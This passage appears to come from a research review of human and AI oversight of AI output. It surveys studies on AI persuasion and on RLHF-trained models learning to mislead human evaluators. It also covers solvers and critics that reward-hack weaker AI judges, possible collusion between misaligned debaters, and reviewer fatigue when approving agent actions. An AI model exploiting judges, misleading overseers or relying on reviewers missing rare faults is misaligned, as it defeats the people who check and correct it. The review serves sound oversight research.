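Whether the AI's help improved accuracy depended on what people saw. When they saw only its search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy on doubtful sentences rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy where the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Showing people opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" neither helped nor misled them, perhaps because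 this version gave them twice as much to read as any other.

Part of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice. The 91.3% figure came from an experiment open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the 89.3% figure used verdicts from the first round. In a later round, individuals' unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%, and showing people evidence no longer helped. Showing them the full report with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate (p = 0.004). The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured its benefit, which probably makes the benefit look slightly larger than it is.

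For a safety case, a more serious limitation is that people saw only the sentences the AI was unsure about. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about. Better judges could not have corrected those. An AI that was deliberately misleading people might be confidently wrong much more often.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether the approach works more widely. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and unsafe plans for AI agents. The majority or most common answer among groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a model from Anthropic's Sonnet family was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so always choosing whichever was right would have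 scored 78.0%. But no method reliably identified which to trust. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the best rule for choosing between the person and the AI averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

Help from the AI made people's mistakes more like its own. In one version, people saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of the three was right, people seldom picked the right one, and did so only 11% of the time on the questions about lying.

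In a second version, a Gemini model split each task into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. On questions about culture, it answered 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. On items that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues cannot show that they assigned people to the versions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these changes.

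### True and false alarms

Help can therefore make judges more accurate on good outputs but less accurate on bad ones. When Shi and colleagues' judges assessed detailed plans for AI agents, both kinds of help raised accuracy on safe plans. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's. But in the 2022 experiment with summaries, help made people better at finding planted flaws. The effect depends largely on whether the assistant finds the flaw and, if it doesn't, on how hard the judge looks for it.

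In a hypothetical example, the engineer assesses 1,000 ordinary outputs, of which 200 are flawed. She also assesses 100 misleading outputs, each with a flaw that an AI system has hidden where the assistant rarely looks. Without the assistant, she rejects 60% of flawed outputs of either kind and 20% of sound ones. The assistant flags 90% of the ordinary flawed outputs, 20% of the misleading ones and 10% of the sound ones. When it flags an output, she rejects it 90% of the time if it is flawed and 50% if it is sound. When it flags nothing, she relaxes and rejects only 20% of flawed outputs and 5% of sound ones.

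| How she judges | True alarms (200 ordinary flawed outputs) | False alarms (800 sound outputs) | Accuracy on ordinary outputs | True alarms (100 misleading outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 120 | 160 | 76% | 60 |
| With the assistant, relaxing when it flags nothing | 166 | 76 | 89% | 34 |
| With the assistant, searching as hard as before | 174 | 184 | 79% | 66 |

With the assistant, the judge catches more ordinary flaws and raises fewer than half as many false alarms, but she accepts 66 misleading outputs instead of 40. If she searched unflagged outputs as hard as she does alone, she would catch more misleading outputs than she does without the assistant. But she would also reject more sound outputs than in either of the other two cases, and she would save no time.

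Across all 1,100 outputs, relaxing still raises her accuracy from 75% to 84%. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would prefer the assistant as long as misleading outputs made up less than a third of the total.

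## AI systems that persuade judges or are trained to win their approval

The share of misleading outputs in that example was an assumption. An AI system might mislead judges often because it is very persuasive, or because training rewarded it for whatever judges accepted. The largest persuasion experiments measure political opinions, and most recent training experiments use AI models as judges, so most of the evidence on how often human judges would reach the wrong verdict is indirect.

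### How far AI systems move opinions

In typed conversation, AI systems now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI model or a human, without knowing which. They rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

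The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how well each of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written instead.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
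|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the volume of its writing. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims.

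Making an AI model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a study with 76,977 British participants, found that models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. But under that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In a separate test on open models, choosing the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive moved opinions a further 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

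The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Persuasion also did not rise with the number of false claims once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making many claims.

These effects depend on people sitting down for a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Tadepalli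 (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the large effects in experiments have not carried over to the real world.

This limit gives little protection to someone judging AI output, because reading the AI's case is her job. The fact that persuasion fades doesn't help much either, because a judge gives her verdict straight after reading the arguments, when the effect is strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

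### From opinions to factual verdicts

There is no ground truth about whether the government should adopt a policy, so a 13-point rise in agreement is not an error rate. The participants heard only one side, which makes the setting closer to consultancy than to debate, and nobody paid them to be right or asked them to check anything. A persuader who changes minds with true claims and a good case also counts as a success just as much as one who does so with false claims.

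Whether a shift in opinion changes a verdict depends on the judge's starting confidence. A judge who moves from 10% to 23% confidence in a false claim still rejects it, but one who moves from 45% to 58% accepts it. Most judges in Michael and colleagues' hidden-story debates started near 50%, so a 13-point push in one direction would have decided most of the verdicts, though an opponent pushing the other way might have cancelled it.

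The political experiments are more informative about whether people notice false claims. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker to estimate the share of each persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This share was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). People's feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

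Participants had little chance to check the claims, because 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and write a reply. An engineer who took five minutes to check each claim would need about three hours. If the number of claims persuades people regardless of accuracy, a debate between two equally fluent AI systems will favour the truth only if the judge checks some of the claims. Word limits make checking easier, and most of the debate experiments with people had them.

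Judges in those experiments also knew that an adviser might be arguing for a false answer, which offers some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that disclosed a chatbot's purpose, which was to persuade people, and its exact instructions. People who saw the notice changed their views less on all 60 policy issues, while a label had only a small effect.

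However, resisting persuasion does not make a judge more accurate if she also resists the truth, as some judges did when GPT-4 was the consultant in the hidden-story experiments. The researchers cannot use shifts in opinion to tell healthy scepticism from blanket distrust, because they have no right answer to score the shifts against.

### Training a model on human approval

Persuasion studies mostly test generally trained models that are told to persuade. A model that learns from judges' verdicts might become misleading without being told to persuade. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using small models and two tasks with known answers. One task was to answer two-option questions about QuALITY stories and argue for the answer, and the other was to write programs.

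For the stories, the researchers trained models against two simulated judges. One was trained on the human verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

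Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced each output. False acceptances are wrong outputs that the evaluators judged to be right.

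| Task and source of reward | False acceptances before and after training | All wrong verdicts before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judge trained on debate verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, judge trained on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models became hardly any more accurate. Evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and evaluators missed its remaining mistakes far less often.

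For the stories with a judge trained on general preferences, about half the model's answers were right both before and after training. At that rate, the error figures imply that J, the gap between people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. After training, the evaluators' verdicts were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the same people had done better on the untrained model with the same time limit.

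The programming result also matters for testing simulated judges because it shows that a judge can imitate people closely and still train a model to exploit them. Verdicts from a simple rule based on the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Training against that rule still produced programs that fooled people more often, because the rule shared people's weakness.

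### A dispute about the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found serious problems. In the story tasks, the simulated judges never saw the story. The model in training saw only a short opening passage, which contained too little information to settle the answer for 86–88% of questions. Since it could not learn to answer correctly, the main way left for it to earn more reward was to sound convincing. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

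Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the stories with a general-preference judge, using a newer model and giving both the model and the judge the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the judge. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older set-up. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

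Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from one of the simulated judges because people with limited time cannot check a long text either. They also said that many training systems cut off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its methods as standard practice.

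The 45 people's false acceptances rose, and that remains the most direct measurement of training making human judges worse, but the critique changes the explanation for the rise. In the story tasks, the reward contained almost no information about the truth, so these results are weak evidence that ordinary training misleads people. They are better evidence about training on questions that judges cannot check at all, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to prevent.

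### A stronger model against a weaker judge

Google DeepMind ran a cleaner test, using AI models for every role. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. Its rewards came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers had an answer key but, except in one comparison run, used it only to measure accuracy.

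In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first criticised the solution in front of the judge. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Both copies shared one set of weights and learned together.

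Under ordinary training, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver learned habits that won the judge's approval without solving the problem. Less than a third of the way through training, one of these habits appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts matched the truth less and less.

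With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so would not know when to stop training. The debate safety case also requires training to continue while the agent is in use, which would be dangerous if the judge were steadily becoming less reliable.

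The researchers then weakened the judge further by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to 50 words. The solver exploited this judge faster, and a single critique gave less protection. Letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the standard judge, although early tests with that judge had found no benefit from the extra turn.

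### The critic can exploit the judge too

These results required a limit of 50 to 150 words on each critique. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the word limit prevents the critic from explaining them fully.

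Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded late in training. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but earned reward only when the judge rejected one. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because the problems in the Wells experiment were too easy for the model used.

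Parrish and colleagues' single-turn debates and the experiments on political persuasion suggest that people may share the judge's preference for length. But a person might notice a crude tactic after seeing it a few times, whereas this judge could not learn. The solver and the judge were also similar models, and they may not differ in the way a person differs from a much more capable AI system.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic can learn to lead the judge to the truth. They used the answer key to reward it whenever the judge reached the right verdict, whether that meant attacking a solution or defending it. The critic improved only slowly. A separate test showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. An honest and capable assistant may therefore fail to help a judge who is too stubborn or erratic to follow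 it.

### When a critique helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when a critic helps, without training any of the models. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, the same setup without the critic.

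The researchers scored judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not score well by accepting every solution. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves rather than repeating what they had read.

| Solver and judge | Change in score with debate | Right verdicts the judge had checked, without and with a critic |
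|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the instructions | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues describe the pattern as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

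Where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while false rejections hardly changed. Egashira and colleagues' experiments with broken checkers suggest that reducing false acceptances is more valuable than reducing false rejections. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

However, these judges may have relied on help that training would remove. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, as if the judge had largely adopted the critic's opinion. That works when a critic says honestly whether it agrees. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained objected to almost everything, so a judge could learn very little from the fact that it objected and would have to rely on the content of the objection.

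Nobody has tested these two conditions on people, but the experiments on critiques and explanations suggest that the second is often not met. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both before using debate. To do this with human judges, a developer would have to compare the critic's accuracy with the judges' accuracy and record how often the judges check the critic's claims.

### People as auditors of AI judges

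If people check too little, a developer could stop asking them for individual verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton set out this position for their Google DeepMind team in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They expect current AI models to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

Their main reason is that people cannot supply verdicts fast enough for training, which needs them on a great many attempts, each of which can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). Automatic tests cannot replace people either, because even in programming tasks they miss things such as whether the code is easy to maintain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process counteracts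 it. If so, replacing the AI judge with a panel of experts would not solve the problem.

Under the proposal, the debate safety case no longer has to assume that a simulated judge copies people faithfully, because the AI judge doesn't have to agree with anyone. The developer must instead show that training under these rules produces a model that behaves correctly, and someone has to assess the evidence for that.

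In the mathematics experiments, the answer key supplied this evidence. It showed that word limits helped, but that showing the judge two solutions to compare and making the solver write in numbered steps both did worse than ordinary training. Both ideas were reasonable, and a person designing rules without an answer key might well have chosen either. For tasks with no answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest experimenting on smaller models and treating a more powerful AI judge's verdicts as correct. That could work for all but the most powerful models, which have no stronger judge.

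Auditing gives people a better chance of not being fooled than mass judging does. A thousand hours is enough for 10,000 six-minute verdicts or 125 eight-hour audits, and an auditor with a full day can run code, consult colleagues and trace a claim to its source. Training also does not directly reward the model for fooling the auditors. When Kenton and colleagues read transcripts from their own experiments, with some automated help, they easily recognised the solver's tricks and the critic's bluster.

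But auditors can miss an increase in errors if training also makes errors harder to see. In a hypothetical example, auditors review 1,000 outputs that the AI judge has accepted, of which 100 are wrong. If they miss wrong outputs at the same rate as Wen and colleagues' programmers did before training, they find 70. Later in training, 130 of 1,000 are wrong, but the auditors now miss them at the programmers' rate after training and find only 68. The true error rate has risen by nearly a third, but the audit suggests a slight improvement.

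Whether a model trained against an AI judge would also fool human auditors depends on how much the weaknesses of people and AI judges overlap. If the model learns to exploit a flaw that only the AI judge has, auditors should notice. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that people and AI judges share some flaws, since models trained against automatic judges also fooled people more often. Chandna and colleagues' critique leaves it unclear how large the effect would be in a well-built training run.

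Revising the rules after each audit could also bring back judge hacking in a weaker form. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of rules and keeps the set whose outputs get the fewest complaints from auditors. That set may have produced the fewest errors, or the errors that auditors find hardest to see. Choosing among 20 options selects for the auditors' approval, as training would, but much less strongly than thousands of training steps.

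The auditors would also have to vouch for the model at the start of training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They assume that the models are not misaligned enough to do this when training begins. To support that assumption, people would have to weigh indirect evidence about a model's goals, which is harder than settling a leaf question such as whether transcript 3,118 is missing.

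## Fatigue and the detection of rare errors

The experiments on debate and AI critiques give little evidence about fatigue, because most used short texts and short sessions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each person judged one debate of about 600 words. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot for their two-turn debates, the median judgment took 117 seconds when the judge had access to the story. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment read at most 900 words per debate and do not seem to have been tired by it. Of the 16 who answered a survey afterwards, 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. The main results of these studies do not show whether judges' accuracy changed the longer they worked.

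Judges in the experiments also encountered faults far more often than they would in real oversight, since they usually heard as many arguments for wrong answers as for right ones. An engineer reviewing a good AI research agent's work might encounter one serious fault in 100 outputs, or in 10,000. AISI lists this as an open problem for human auditors, who may find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. Psychologists have studied the same difficulty in airport baggage screeners for years.

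### Time on watch

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a person keeps watch for longer. It often appears after about 15 minutes when people have to notice occasional simple signals, and sooner if the task is hard. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, describe three explanations: sustained attention uses up a limited resource, monotony causes lapses, or people save effort by deciding faster and becoming less willing to report a target. The third fits inspection work better. It predicts fewer false alarms as well as fewer detections, and laboratory studies of professional screeners have found both.

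European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a stretch. Over four months at an international airport, Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners continue for up to an hour while 19 others kept to the limit. Detection fell with time only when the workload was high. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez also found a decline only at high workload. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

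The four-month study may understate fatigue. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the results for later minutes come disproportionately from people who still felt alert, and the average session in the long-session group lasted only 35 minutes. Even so, both studies suggest that limiting hours would not protect a reviewer who has to decide too quickly.

### Why people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. They were also much quicker to decide that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

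Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. The miss rates were 30% in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to a summary of the study, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

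The effect can be even larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average increase in misses when targets were rare, with no significant difference between professionals and novices. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. The true size of the average effect is also less certain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen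 when journals favour striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

### A test set half full of faults

Caruso and colleagues also separated two possible causes. Rarity might make targets harder to tell apart from everything else, or it might make people demand more evidence before they report one. They found no reliable change in the first and a large change in the second. Signal detection theory measures the first, called sensitivity, as

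d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of faults a judge reports, F is the share of sound items she wrongly reports, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge can keep the same d′ while lowering both H and F.

Suppose a developer tests the engineer on 1,000 outputs, half of them faulty. She misses 7% of the faults and raises false alarms on 5% of the sound outputs, which gives a d′ of 3.12. She then reviews 10,000 real outputs, of which 1% are faulty, and her miss rate rises to 30%, as it did for Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers. If her d′ stays the same, her false-alarm rate falls to about 0.5%.

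| | Test set | Real use, as the test predicts | Real use, after her threshold moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 500 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Faults missed | 35 | 7 | 30 |
| False alarms | 25 | 495 | 47 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% |

The test understates missed faults by a factor of more than four, even though the engineer's overall accuracy is higher in use than in the test. Her stricter threshold is sensible if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, since it prevents 448 false alarms and causes 23 more missed faults. But in a safety case, one missed fault may matter more than all the false alarms together.

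### Attempts to make people more alert

Most judges miss more targets when targets are rare, so the extra misses are partly systematic error. In 2007, Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including slowing responses, having searchers work in pairs and adding common targets to help people notice rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked. Searchers given short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on their answers, found more rare targets afterwards but also raised more false alarms.

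The bursts probably work by changing how often people expect a target. False feedback can do the same. Searchers became more willing to report a target when experimenters told them they had missed targets that did not exist. But a developer could hardly rely on deceiving its own reviewers for long. Accurate feedback after every decision can make people less willing to report a target, because it keeps confirming that most items are fine. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the threshold shifted more in studies that gave such feedback than in studies that gave none.

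Some misses are simpler slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "absent" can get into the habit of pressing that button before they have finished looking. Letting judges undo their last decision might correct some of these mistakes, but it would not help a judge who never noticed the fault.

### Planted test items

Airports test screeners during ordinary work by using software to add a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When screeners report a threat, they learn at once whether it was planted. Under European rules, screeners who find too few of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. The planted images also mean that screeners see threat images more often, which should keep them more alert.

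Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners found 88% of planted threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34% were rated unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where nobody would hide one. Screeners may learn to spot such images instead of real threats, and a good score does not show how well they would detect carefully hidden items. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that American screeners failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in an internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2015. The two figures come from different countries and different kinds of test, so the gap between them suggests, but does not prove, that scores on planted images overstate how well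 screeners detect real threats.

A developer could similarly plant faults in AI outputs. For example, it might take a sound honesty-test script, alter the loading function so that it drops long transcripts, and put the script in the engineer's queue. If she reviewed 100 outputs a day and 2% had planted faults, she would see about 500 in a working year. Her results would show how many faults of this kind she catches at her normal pace, and whether she catches fewer late in the day or when the queue is long. The developer would have to remove each planted fault and have someone review the original output, much as airports rescreen any bag that had a planted image.

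Planted faults cannot measure blind spots shared by the people who plant them. If every engineer at the company thinks length limits are harmless, nobody will plant one as a fault. Frequently planting one kind of fault may also not make judges more alert to other kinds. Players of the screening game seemed to adjust to each item's frequency separately, and adding common targets did not help Wolfe's searchers find rare ones. The planted faults would have to resemble the sabotage the developer fears, so the developer needs some idea of what that sabotage would look like.

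### Approving an AI agent's actions

Anthropic has run a similar test on people who approve an AI agent's actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

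A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some decisions. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which makes the two rates hard to compare.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

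Human approval would have added little to the automatic check. People stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's.

Anthropic ran this study while preparing to replace manual approval with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a temporary environment with no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. Those who had seen 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, in which case the decline with session length reflects differences between testers as well as fatigue. Fatigue and a growing expectation that every request is safe would also look the same in these data. Even with these limitations, a detection rate near 14% is not reassuring, particularly since the commands were obviously dangerous.

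Many people avoid permission requests entirely. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do, for example because it named a script without showing its contents. A rested and attentive person would have had the same difficulty judging those requests.

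Users can approve more of an agent's actions automatically without supervising it less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for the moments that need it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because a reviewer's attention is limited, a filter that sends her 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. At a minute each, 500 decisions would take more than eight hours. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. One filter sends the reviewer 500 actions, including nine dangerous ones, and a stricter filter sends 50, including eight. If she misses 30% of the dangerous actions in the long queue and 10% in the short one, she stops 6.3 on average with the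 first filter and 7.2 with the second. The shorter queue helps partly because it takes less time to review and partly because dangerous actions make up 16% of it instead of 1.8%.

### Reviewing code that looks finished

Code review takes longer than approving a command and allows more careful checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

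Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find defects, but fixing them also took time. Participants also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A developer who used keystrokes to check whether reviewers were working could therefore underestimate their effort on the tasks where they succeeded.

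These misses had little to do with rarity, since four of the six tasks began with faulty code. Participants also improved over the session, resolving 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice and feedback evidently outweighed any fatigue over so few tasks.

Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a developer could not rely on occasional visible failures to keep reviewers alert.

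Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who delegate work to agents get less practice at the reasoning that oversight requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their expertise. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, so reviewers who lose skill could leave more defects unresolved. However, the experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and it did not test whether using agents causes a loss of skill.

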